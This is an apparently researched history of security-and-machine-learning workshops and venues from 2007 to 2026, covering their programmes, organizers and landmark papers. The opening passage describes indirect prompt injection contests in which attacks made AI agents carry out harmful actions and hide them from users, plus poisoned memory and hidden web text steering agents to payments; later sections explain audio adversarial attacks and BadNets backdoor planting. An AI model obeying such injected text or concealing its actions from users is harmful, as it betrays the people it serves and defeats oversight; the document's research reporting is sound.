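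Machine learning and security audiences both saw the work before its formal publication at AISec in November 2023. Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues showed a poster at an ICML workshop on conversational AI and spoke at Black Hat, a conference for security professionals. The software developer Simon Willison (Willison, in *Compromising LLMs*) called the accompanying paper the most thorough review of prompt injection he had seen.

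Machine learning researchers responded with benchmarks, models trained to resist injections, and simpler defences. One, called spotlighting, uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. Another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On a standard benchmark with fixed attacks, as few as 1% of injections got past these two defences. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack, more than 95% got past each.

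*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later reported success rates from a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To count as a success, an attack had to make the model carry out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave any sign of it out of its final reply to the user. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and omit it from its summary. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

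These rates suggest progress since 2023, when first drafts often worked, though the two results aren't strictly comparable. The contestants could also see the conversation and knew which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But 0.5% is still one success in 200 attempts, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing. The contest now recurs with new scenarios and models, most recently in August 2026, according to the dates in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

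*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that the fixed prompts of 2023 are now easy to filter, and that existing methods of training one model to attack another found no successful injection against the leading models. The one reported exception was GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI keeps private.

AI agents were still vulnerable in the summer of 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counts four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days that July. Their methods included poisoned memory, which Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated on a mock assistant. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the same month the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt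 Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

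## The Deep Learning and Security workshop at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

The first Deep Learning and Security workshop (DLS) took place in San Francisco on 24 May 2018. It was the only new workshop among the six held with the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy that year. Ciocarlie (2018), in *IEEE Computer Society Symposium on Security and Privacy Workshops Report 2018*, put its attendance at about 153. The next largest workshop had 52 attendees, and the other five had 160 in total.

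Nikolaos Vasiloglou of the security company Symantec chaired the workshop, and Roberto Perdisci of the University of Georgia chaired its program committee. The steering committee consisted of Dawn Song of Berkeley, Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain. Two AISec editors, Biggio and Rubinstein, reviewed papers.

The workshop's call for papers was mostly about using deep learning to solve security problems such as finding malware. IEEE's *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2018) lists seven research questions, and only one concerns learning in the presence of an adversary. "Learning in adversarial environments" is also the last of its eleven security topics.

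### The 21 papers of 2018

The programme was much more evenly divided than the call. Under the counting rule used above for AISec, 11 papers used learning for security and 10 were about the security of learning systems:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| *Learning for security* | |
| Detecting malicious traffic, websites, look-alike names or programs | 7 |
| Detecting clickbait and fake reviews | 2 |
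| Recognizing users by their mouse movements | 1 |
| Finding software bugs | 1 |
| *Security of learning systems* | |
| Creating adversarial examples (audio, text, road signs, images) | 5 |
| Defending against adversarial examples | 2 |
| Disguising malicious behaviour as normal, or resisting such disguises | 2 |
| Flaws in deep learning software | 1 |

The two papers on disguises could be counted in either half. Even without them, 8 of 21 papers would be on learning systems, a slightly larger share than the 3 of 9 at AISec that October. Two of the three keynotes and the best paper were also about adversarial examples.

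### Making a recording transcribe as something else

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered recordings so that a speech recognition system transcribed them as any phrase they chose. Speech had seemed harder to attack than images because a transcriber can produce any sentence, while an image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels. The best earlier attack of this kind could only produce phrases that sounded like the original.

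The target was Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech system. It cuts audio into 50 frames a second and, for each frame, assigns a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol. To turn a string of symbols into text, it merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. If a dash stands for the blank, "hheel-lo" and "hel-lo--" both become "hello".

Many strings therefore give the same phrase, and an attacker doesn't care which one the system produces. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the method used to train DeepSpeech, adds up the probabilities of all these strings. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

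In an invented recording of two frames, the strings "aa", "a-" and "-a" all produce the target "a", where "-" is the blank. If the first frame gives "a" a probability of 0.1 and the blank 0.2, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.3, the strings' probabilities sum to 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.06, and the loss is 2.81. If a small change to the sound raises the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3 in the first frame and 0.5 and 0.4 in the second, the sum becomes 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37.

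Carlini and Wagner assumed a white-box attacker, who can calculate how each tiny piece of the sound wave affects this loss. For a recording x and a target phrase t, the attack looks for a change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · CTC(x + δ, t), subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ.

This resembles their attack on the ten detectors, with a limit on loudness added. The limit τ caps the peak of the change relative to the peak of the recording, in decibels. At −20 dB, the change can peak at no more than a tenth of the recording's peak. The attack starts with a generous limit, finds a change that works, then lowers the limit and continues from there until it finds no solution. Minimizing the peak directly tends to make the search swing back and forth without settling.

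They tried ten wrong transcriptions for each of 100 recordings and got an exact match every time. The average change was −31 dB, or about a thirty-fifth of the recording's peak, which they compared to the difference between background noise in a quiet room and someone talking. Each example took about an hour on one graphics processor, or a few minutes each when they made ten at once.

A second version of the attack stopped optimizing letters that the system already transcribed as intended. This lowered the average distortion to −38 dB, but the examples were guaranteed to work only if the system chose the most likely symbol in each frame instead of comparing several whole transcriptions. Carlini and Wagner could also make the system transcribe classical music as speech, with distortion of −20 dB. Hiding speech was easiest, since changes below −45 dB made the system transcribe nothing.

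The attack had a perfect success rate, but only when the altered recordings reached the system as files. Playing them through a speaker destroyed the effect, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that this limited the real-world threat. Security researchers had already built voice commands that worked through a speaker, but they had to synthesize new sounds rather than alter an existing recording. The paper followed the conventions of image research by assuming a white-box attacker and making only small changes to the recordings, and it won the top award at a security workshop.

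Other researchers soon relaxed both assumptions. Rohan Taori and colleagues presented a black-box version at DLS a year later. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023) describes a later method whose changes were imperceptible and still worked when the audio was played aloud.

### Two keynotes on what counts as an adversarial example

Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the paper by Szegedy's team, but later wanted it to have a broader meaning. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) defined adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. The attacker could make a large change to an existing input or create a new one. He counted his own photo of an apple in a mesh bag as an adversarial example, which a leading vision model had tagged only as "material".

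He explained that researchers kept to small changes because of labels. To score a model on arbitrary pictures, someone has to label each one, which is slow and expensive, but a slightly altered picture can keep the label of the original. The permitted change should therefore be as large as possible without altering what the picture shows, and it doesn't need to be invisible.

Goodfellow called this setup the fruit fly of the field, good for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security. He had hoped that a simple solution would also work outside it, but the best defences came from training directly on the measure used to score them, and they failed against other kinds of change. They also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. He calculated that the strongest defence he knew for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs were adversarial,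 assuming that all errors were equally harmful.

Goodfellow concluded that security research needed some goals of its own. In ordinary machine learning, two models with the same number of errors count as equally good. But an attacker can find one error and send the same input repeatedly, so Goodfellow preferred the model whose errors are harder to find or less useful to an attacker.

David Evans of the University of Virginia was a security researcher who had co-chaired the programme of IEEE S&P twice and of CCS once. His abstract described adversarial examples as "a core problem in information security for thousands of years". In *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, Evans (2018) traced the problem back to the Trojan horse, an invading army that the Trojans classified as a gift. Malware that a detector classifies as harmless is a similar case.

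He compared two definitions. In both, x′ is an altered version of x and the model f gives it the answer t that the attacker wants:

- by behaviour: f(x′) = t and B(x′) = B(x), where B is the behaviour that matters, such as what a malicious program does when it runs
- by distance: f(x′) = t and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε, where Δ measures the size of the change and ε is a fixed limit

Evans's group had built an attack from the first definition. A program took a malicious PDF file, randomly deleted, inserted or replaced parts of it, and opened each variant in an isolated copy of Adobe Reader to check that it was still malicious. It kept the variants that the detector scored as most harmless and repeated the process. Some of the 500 files needed complicated changes, but a single insertion was enough for 162. Raising the detector's sensitivity didn't stop the search. Hiding its score didn't either, because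 a yes-or-no result was enough to guide the program.

He concluded from this that a defence should be designed around what the adversary wants and can do, not around one known attack. He called this the second oldest principle in security.

Human perception can't be tested in a sandbox, so image researchers defined adversarial examples by their distance from the original image instead. Evans named this definition after Biggio's 2013 paper, which was a little unfair because Biggio himself had objected to minimal changes. Evans placed six of the workshop's papers under this definition and three under the one based on behaviour. He objected to the distance definition because any model that divides inputs into classes has adversarial examples of this kind, the limit on the attacker is unnatural, and every example counts as equally valuable.

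An experiment supported the last complaint. Using a black-box attack published at AISec in 2017, his group needed an average of about 60,400 queries per image to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier. The 20 easiest images took about 15,800 each, so an attacker who doesn't mind which images succeed would need about a quarter of the average number of queries.

The geometry seems to have been new to him. Diagrams of classifiers usually show two dimensions, where few points lie near a boundary, but images have thousands of dimensions, and every image lies close to every class. This makes the old problem harder because an attacker can get any wrong answer with a small change to the image.

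Evans also thought the field's standards were low. A table in his earlier talk, *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* (Evans, 2017), gave the chance that a random guess defeats a system as 1 in 2¹²⁸ for cryptography and 1 in 2³² for system security. For adversarial machine learning it gave two figures, 1 in 2¹¹ and 1 in 2⁶ (1 in 64). Carlini (2021) adapted the comparison, crediting Evans, and was harsher. In his version, researchers consider a cipher broken if an attack's chance of success doubles from 1 in 2¹²⁸, but they consider a machine learning defence broken only if that chance rises from one half to one.

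### Carlini on progress, 2019 and 2024

The second call for papers, in IEEE's *2nd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2019), gave equal weight to deep learning for security and the security of deep learning. The programme shrank to nine papers: four on attacks and robustness, two on learning for security, and three in a new session on privacy.

Carlini gave a keynote that year, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which he listed defences from six conferences between 2016 and 2018, including IEEE S&P, CCS, ICLR and NeurIPS, and marked some or all from each as broken. He then returned to part of the list and gave a lesson for each entry. For instance, researchers had learned about gradient masking from the broken S&P 2016 defence. In gradient masking, a defence hides the gradient an attacker would follow but leaves the model's mistakes in place.

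Carlini proposed measuring progress by how much researchers learn rather than by how much robustness they gain. This measure is generous to a field whose defences kept failing, and it would be too generous if researchers had to keep relearning the same lesson. Carlini saw this danger himself. He said that the field had learned less than he had hoped, and he complained of "cargo cult evaluations", which imitate security tests without properly testing security. He also held attack papers to a stricter standard than defence papers, perhaps because a later attack can still expose a mistaken defence.

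He returned in 2024 with a more pessimistic talk called "We are not prepared". According to the abstract in IEEE's *7th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2024), no image classifier was yet more accurate under attack than the early networks LeNet-5 and AlexNet were on ordinary images. He added that conferences such as S&P, which hosts the workshop, still accepted "obviously incorrect" defences.

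### Privacy, anonymous authors and two tracks

The workshop covered privacy before adding the word to its name. It held a session on it in 2019 and a panel in 2022, when IEEE (2022) still listed the meeting as the Deep Learning and Security Workshop. By 2023 the name included privacy, as in IEEE's *6th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2023), and the abbreviation later became DLSP.

The workshop's first call for papers required authors to put their names and affiliations on submissions, and the second had no instructions about this. The *3rd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2020) required anonymous submissions, as did the calls for 2022 to 2025. Two AISec editors led the 2020 program committee, Biggio as chair and Carlini as co-chair.

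The workshop's publication rules changed more than once. In 2018, authors could submit a full paper for the proceedings or a four-page extended abstract that would not appear there, so they could publish a longer version elsewhere. Only two of the 21 accepted papers were extended abstracts. The calls for papers for 2019, 2020 and 2022 offered only archival publication. In 2023, the organizers added non-archival talks, but only on work the authors had already published.

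From 2024, the non-archival track again accepted unpublished work, in abstracts of up to three pages, and the organizers asked for forward-looking ideas. Authors could have the same work under review elsewhere if the other venue allowed it. Researchers could therefore present a result at DLSP and still save it for a main conference, an option that AISec's call had just stopped offering. Six of the 15 papers in 2024 were extended abstracts.

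### The 2025 programme beside that of 2018

IEEE's *8th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2025) lists ten full papers and six extended abstracts.

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 21 | 16 |
| Extended abstracts among them | 2 | 6 |
| Learning for security | 11 | 4 |
| Security of learning systems | 10 | 12 |
| Mainly about private data | 0 | 7 |

The 2025 figure for learning for security is based on the four papers the organizers placed in their session on that topic. One of them attacks a method for disguising speakers' voices and could be counted in another category, which would make the change larger.

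Adversarial examples were no longer the main topic. Two of the new papers were about membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Three more covered ways for several parties to compute or train a model together without revealing their data. Another was about making language models more resistant to jailbreaks. In an extended abstract, Javier Rando and colleagues argued that problems in adversarial machine learning were becoming harder to solve and to evaluate.

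Fewer papers applied machine learning to security, but the topic was still well regarded. The call for papers had announced one best paper award, and the organizers gave two, one for work on membership inference and one for a system that uses language models to detect Android malware.

Wagner, who had co-written two of the 2018 papers, gave a keynote on research opportunities, including prompt injection and secure agents. Yuan Tian of UCLA, who had worked with Evans on the resources that attacks require, gave another. She argued that most security guidance still covered individual components, although AI applications now take in live data and operate other software. She also argued that attackers exploit the gaps between components.

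## Robustness and security workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

NIPS held a workshop on machine learning against an opponent in December 2007, ten months before the first AISec. Richard Lippmann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Pavel Laskov of the Fraunhofer institute FIRST in Germany wanted to know whether different security applications shared problems and solutions, and whether learning could work when someone was tampering with the data. According to the abstract in NeurIPS's *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, the workshop was also meant to start a dialogue between machine learning and computer security and draw the NIPS community's attention to security.

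A month later, in *CfP*, Laskov (2008) invited participants to write full papers for a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. He planned to make final decisions that August, but the issue came out in 2010. One of its four papers was the Berkeley group's taxonomy of attacks. The other three dealt with features that an opponent deletes or corrupts, malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection, and web pages built to fool search engines.

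### The workshop of December 2017

Ten years later the conference had a much larger audience for the subject, and in 2017 it also ran a contest between attacks and defences. NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and Computer Security* lists six organizers for the December 8 workshop: Jacob Steinhardt, Nicolas Papernot, Bo Li, Chang Liu, Percy Liang and Dawn Song. Song and Papernot came from security, while Liang and Steinhardt came from machine learning. The cryptographer Dan Boneh joined Liang and Song on the steering committee. Seven of the 13 program committee members were at Berkeley, and three of the 13 (Carlini, Chen and Tramèr) later edited AISec proceedings.

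The organizers argued that traditional security rests on well-defined attack models and proofs, which learning systems lacked. They said that attackers could target such systems in many ways, that the data was hard to trace to its source, and that security had no clear formal definition. In their *Call for Papers* (2017), Liu, Steinhardt and colleagues therefore asked authors to explain how their work related to security, for instance by describing an attack model. Many machine learning papers on adversarial examples had never specified who the attacker was. The organizers also invited white papers on threat models, which they would judge on clarity and the importance of the question.

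Papers with new results were limited to four pages, plus references and appendices. Published papers could go into an "encore track" with no page limit, so a researcher who had published an attack at CCS could present it to a machine learning audience without writing anything new. There were two submission rounds, and authors in each heard back in about 15 days, which can't have left reviewers much time to check proofs or rerun experiments.

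The programme was broader than the later ones. It included talks on finding domain names generated by malware, detecting intrusions in a cloud service, international security and the formal verification of networks. The organizers had announced one best paper award but gave two, one for an attack and one for a defence.

### The prize attack: a backdoor in a model trained by someone else

Training a large network takes a lot of computing power, so people hire a cloud service to do it or download a network that someone else has trained. Two days before the NIPS deadline in 2017, the price of one Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached its maximum of $144 an hour. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took this as a sign that many researchers were renting such machines, and asked what a dishonest supplier could do.

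In their threat model, the user specifies the network's architecture and accepts the trained network if its accuracy on private test data reaches a target a*. The attacker doesn't see the test data and can't change the architecture, but controls everything else about the training. The backdoor must therefore preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs.

To plant the backdoor, Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them the label the attacker wanted and trained on the enlarged set. For handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in MNIST images. They tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong label. Error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the digits with the trigger. In a related attack, which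 made the network classify each digit with the trigger as the next one up, some of the first-layer filters were dedicated to detecting the trigger.

The example of a network classifying a stop sign as a speed-limit sign also comes from this paper. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Depending on the sticker, the networks classified 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on signs without stickers was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. But the network with the bomb trigger recognized only 76.3% of speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor, so a user who checked each kind of sign separately might have become suspicious. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed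 it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

They then retrained the last layers of a backdoored network, originally trained on American signs, on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Part of the backdoor survived. With the sticker present, the retrained network classified 61.6% of signs correctly, compared with 70.2% for a network retrained from one without a backdoor. An attacker could lower accuracy further by strengthening the neurons that responded to the trigger. Strengthening them 20-fold reduced accuracy with the sticker to 45.1%, but it also left accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs at 68.3%, compared with 72.7% for the network without a backdoor.

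### The prize defence: a proof that covers every small change

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, wanted to end the cycle in which someone publishes a defence and someone else breaks it. For an image x and a network f, they considered every set of output scores that an attacker could produce by changing each pixel by at most ε:

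Z(x) = {f(x + Δ) : |Δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j}.

If the correct label has the highest score in every output that an attack within the limit can produce, no such attack can succeed. But the set of these outputs has a complicated shape, and searching it exactly takes too long for all but small networks. Wong and Kolter replaced it with a larger set that is convex (it has no dents or holes), which makes it much easier to search. Because the larger set contains the original one, if it has no wrong answers, the original has none either.

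The complications come from the network's ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose that the permitted changes to the image can move a unit's input ẑ anywhere between ℓ and u, where ℓ is negative and u positive. Instead of requiring the output z to equal max(0, ẑ), Wong and Kolter allow any z that satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

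With ℓ = −1 and u = 3, a real unit that receives 0 outputs 0, but the relaxed unit may output anything from 0 to 0.75. The larger set therefore includes outputs that the real network cannot produce, so the method can fail to certify a safe image.

Because all these constraints are linear, finding the smallest lead that the correct label can have over another label is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. The program has a variable for every unit in the network, so solving it for every image and every wrong label would be too slow. Wong and Kolter used the program's dual, a related problem for which any permitted solution, even a poor one, gives a lower bound on the smallest lead. If that bound is 0.4, the correct label is at least 0.4 ahead whatever the attacker does. They showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. They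 also used the dual to compute ℓ and u, one layer at a time, which was the slowest part.

Because the bound was cheap enough to compute during training, they could train a network to make its guaranteed worst case as good as possible. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the results were:

| | Ordinary training | Wong and Kolter's training |
|---|---|---|
| Error on unaltered digits | 1.07% | 1.80% |
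| Error under the strongest attack they tried | 81.68% | 4.11% |
| Guaranteed maximum error under any permitted attack | 100% | 5.82% |

The second network's true worst-case error must lie between 4.11% and 5.82%. No amount of testing with attacks could have established the upper limit. The closest rival method, by Aditi Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, could guarantee only that error would not exceed 35%. Steinhardt and Liang also organized the workshop that gave Wong and Kolter the prize.

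The guarantee was much weaker on photographs of house numbers, where the maximum error was above 40% even though each pixel could change by only 0.01. Training on the digits took five hours and 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of computation, and Wong and Kolter considered the method completely infeasible for large photographs. They also acknowledged that other researchers had fooled networks with specially made glasses and simple rotations, attacks that their limit on pixel changes doesn't cover.

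Wong and Kolter's certificate, which covers changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, doesn't cover the BadNets triggers either. Turning one dark pixel bright changes it by far more than that, so a digit classifier could have the certificate and still contain the backdoor. Gu and colleagues started from a commercial relationship and worked out what a dishonest party could do without being caught, whereas Wong and Kolter started from a set of perturbations they could reason about mathematically. Security researchers usually work the way Gu and colleagues did. Evans's two definitions of an adversarial example, by behaviour and by distance, differ in much the same way as these two approaches.

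Both teams later published their prize-winning workshop papers elsewhere. Wong and Kolter's paper appeared in the 2018 ICML proceedings. A revised version of BadNets, the more security-focused of the two, came out in 2019 in the journal *IEEE Access* rather than at a main security conference.

### Privacy in 2019, safety in 2021

According to ICML's *Workshop on the Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019), the workshop's ten organizers hoped to agree on a rigorous framework for describing attacks. Five of them had organized the 2017 meeting, and two others, Boneh and Tramèr, had served on its committees. The three newcomers, Evans, Somesh Jha and Patrick McDaniel, all worked in security.

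The organizers of ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019) kept the four-page limit and allowed submissions that were under review or had recently appeared elsewhere. In their call for papers, they described test-time attacks as "exploratory" and training-time attacks as "causative", terms from the taxonomy that Huang and colleagues had presented at AISec. They accepted 33 posters. Several were on encrypted data or differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model's output can reveal about one person. Judging by the titles, none was about detecting spam, malware or intrusions, which had been the focus of the 2007 workshop.

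The organizers of the 2020 ICLR workshop *Towards Trustworthy ML* complained that too much research addressed mathematically convenient problems that were "hard to translate to the threats that target real-world systems". They invited unconventional ideas, even if the early solutions had weaker guarantees than known techniques.

In 2021 an ICLR workshop aimed to connect security research with AI safety, which also covers harm that no attacker intends, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. ICLR's *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* lists Xinyun Chen, Cihang Xie, Ali Shafahi, Bo Li, Ding Zhao, Tom Goldstein and Dawn Song as organizers and describes the workshop as a first attempt to bridge the two communities. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with risks from advanced AI, gave $3,000, which helped pay for prizes and free registrations, according to Good Ventures'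 *International Conference on Learning Representations*.

Few of the 50 papers dealt with safety in this sense, and no title mentioned a language model. Four papers were about making learning agents behave safely or morally, or testing whether they did. At least ten were about poisoning or backdoors, compared with two or three of the 33 at ICML in 2019, so the concern behind BadNets had spread quickly.

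The organizers also stopped allowing presentations of published work. ICLR's *Call for Papers* (2021) excluded anything that had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, including that year's main conference. This reserved the workshop for new research, but security researchers could no longer present papers already published at CCS.

### The AdvML series

Wong and Kolter, the 2017 prizewinners, were among the 12 organizers of *A Blessing in Disguise*, a 2021 ICML workshop on the prospects and perils of adversarial machine learning. Hang Su opened the programme. The speakers included Carlini, Tramèr and Pintor, so people from AISec still took part in a meeting run mostly by machine learning researchers.

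The AdvML Frontiers series followed at ICML in July 2022. Its organizers were Sijia Liu, Pin-Yu Chen, Dongxiao Zhu, Wong, Kathrin Grosse, Hima Lakkaraju and Sanmi Koyejo. They presented attacks partly as a tool, since deceptive inputs could help researchers make models more robust, easier to explain and fairer. The best paper, listed in AdvML Frontiers' *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), studied people who adapt their behaviour to a model's decisions. Such people are hard to place in a threat model because they may not intend any harm.

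The organizers accepted 53 papers. The paper numbers run up to 91, so there were probably about that many submissions. Seven of the 53 were in a "blue sky" track for two-page ideas, which did not require the usual results. One proposed a way of modelling threats to AI systems. Papers could also be under review elsewhere if the other venue allowed it.

Biggio and Jha gave keynotes in 2022, but the use of machine learning for security had moved to a separate ICML workshop on the same day. That workshop was meant to introduce machine learning researchers to cybersecurity, and its programme included a talk called "Cyber 101 for Data Scientists and Mathematicians".

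ICLR held a workshop devoted to backdoors in 2023. The workshop's organizers listed eight related meetings since 2017 (ICLR's *Related Workshops*), three of them at computer vision conferences, where the attacks are on images.

The third AdvML Frontiers meeting, at NeurIPS in December 2024, focused on large multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text. AdvML Frontiers' *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) covers both how to attack these models and how to use them to attack others. The organizers also added a track for demonstrations of working systems. NeurIPS's *3rd Workshop on New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning (AdvML-Frontiers)* lists ten organizers, including six of the original seven, an unusually stable group for workshops at these conferences.

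### Language models and agents

None of the 146 workshops that ICML and NeurIPS accepted for 2026 has "adversarial" in its title. The three with "security" in their titles are all about language models or the agents built on them.

One workshop began at EurIPS, a European machine learning conference, in December 2025. In EurIPS's *Foundations of Language Model Security* (2025), the organizers complained that researchers had catalogued countless attacks and defences without understanding why the weaknesses exist. The workshop now has a place at NeurIPS in Paris, which meets on December 12 and 13, 2026. NeurIPS's *Foundations of Language Model Security* calls for systems that are secure by design, and points to the lack of a firm separation between instructions and data, the weakness behind prompt injection. Wong and Kolter also wanted to replace the arms race with guarantees. They could write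 down the set of permitted changes to an image, but nobody has an equally convenient description of everything an attacker might write in an email.

The other two belong to a series called Agents in the Wild, which ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS all accepted in a single year. Song organized the first workshop with seven others, including Chenguang Wang and Ruoxi Jia, and ICLR's *Agents in the Wild* presents it as the first dedicated venue for the safety and security of deployed agents. Its main concern was that agents take irreversible actions. The first workshop received 235 submissions and expected 800 people, according to ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild*. AISec accepted 39 papers in its nineteenth year. The second workshop added the problem of agents that interact mainly with one another. NeurIPS's *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild*, due to meet in Sydney, also invites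 researchers in systems and policy.

Song, a security researcher, had also helped organize the 2017, 2019 and 2021 workshops. Her involvement gave some continuity between the 2017 workshop and the newest ones, though most of her fellow organizers had changed.

### Competing for a room every year

A workshop at a machine learning conference has to win its place again each year, and the competition has become severe:

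| Conference, 2026 | Valid proposals | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| ICML | 247 | 44 | 18% |
| NeurIPS | 454 | 102 | 22% |

ICLR (2026) explained that the number of rooms in Rio de Janeiro limited how many workshops it could hold. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, reported that the number of proposals had risen from about 150 the year before. They considered about 70 proposals excellent but rejected more than a third of those, partly on personal taste. At least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and they accepted only a handful of these. An ICML workshop proposal therefore had a lower chance of acceptance than a paper at AISec in 2024.

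Zamzmi and colleagues tell NeurIPS proposers that belonging to a series neither helps nor hurts a proposal. They ask proposers to answer "Why now?", explain how the workshop differs from earlier ones, and include new organizers if it continues a series. They also reject proposals with more than eight organizers, a limit that would have excluded the 12-person team of 2021 and the ten-person team of 2024. Neu and Paquette sometimes preferred a new group to an established one on the same subject.

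These rules favor proposals on the newest subject and make it hard for a stable community to form around a workshop. They probably explain some of the changes in workshop names and organizers since 2017. They explain less of the move from images to language models, because AISec made the same move without having to compete with hundreds of other proposals.

The current NeurIPS rules also exclude work that has appeared at conferences on machine learning "or related fields". An encore track like the one in 2017 would be hard to fit within these rules, but security researchers can still try out new work at NeurIPS before publishing it at CCS.

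Egor Zverev, Aideen Fay, Sahar Abdelnabi and others organized the *LLM Safety and Security Workshop* (2025) in Copenhagen, four days before the EurIPS workshop. They took only posters on work already accepted by one of 21 conferences and journals, or by an associated workshop on the subject. The list included all four main security conferences as well as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Because the work had already been reviewed, the organizers promised answers within three days and gave priority to those who applied first.

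## Invited meetings at Dagstuhl, Palo Alto and Stanford

Security and machine learning researchers attended invited meetings together at Dagstuhl in 2012 and 2022, in Palo Alto in 2017 and at Stanford in 2026. The organizers of these meetings chose the participants and let most of them decide what to talk about, whereas the Copenhagen organizers relied on other venues' reviewers to select the work.

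### A week at Dagstuhl in 2012

Schloss Dagstuhl is a computer science centre in the German countryside where invited researchers live and work together for several days. Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar of Berkeley, Laskov of Tübingen and Roli of Cagliari ran a workshop there from 9 to 14 September 2012, with Nelson as coordinator. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012) lists 29 participants, including Lippmann, who had organized the 2007 NIPS workshop with Laskov, and Lowd, who had studied good-word attacks on spam filters. Google, Microsoft, SoundCloud and Germany's federal information security office each had one participant. Ten of the 29 came from the organizers' three universities.

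The organizers set out the field's open problems in a manifesto, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 12371)* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013). Some were familiar tasks, such as detecting attacks and analysing malware. The methods they emphasized most were formal approaches with provable security guarantees, which few researchers had worked on. They also named applications outside security where someone might gain by fooling a model, including plagiarism detection, copyright enforcement and sentiment analysis. In a separate report with the same title, Joseph and colleagues list the subjects of the 22 talks, among them digital forensics, deceptive advertisements and using machine learning for attacks.

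The participants wanted learning researchers to include the adversary in the learning problem, for example by treating training as a game against an attacker. They found that people in security were uneasy about machine learning and reluctant to use it, so they called for interpretable models and for human operators who would guide the learning and check its results. Properly defining what security means for a learning algorithm and creating benchmarks to measure it probably required both fields.

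A year later, Biggio's team of researchers from Cagliari and Tübingen published *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which showed how to evade detectors by following a model's gradient. Six of its eight authors had been at Dagstuhl. They may well have written it anyway, since Laskov and Roli knew each other well enough to organize the week together. None of the seven authors on Szegedy's team had been there, and the organizers could hardly have known to invite people who were not working on security.

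### One day in Palo Alto, 2017

The US Army Research Office supported a one-day workshop on adversarial learning in Palo Alto on 14 September 2017. Its organizers were Patrick McDaniel, Dan Boneh, Kamalika Chaudhuri, David Evans, Somesh Jha, Dawn Song and Ananthram Swami.

McDaniel, Boneh and colleagues (2017) asked in their opening slides, *Welcome*, how accurate and resilient machine learning can be, and whether people can have its benefits without losing their privacy. They also asked which vulnerabilities are general and which come from particular techniques. Defenders need to know this because replacing a technique removes only the weaknesses specific to it. On the practical side, they asked which countermeasures would work and what each application needed. Other questions covered fairness, how to teach the subject, and whether a system should understand its surroundings just because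 it can.

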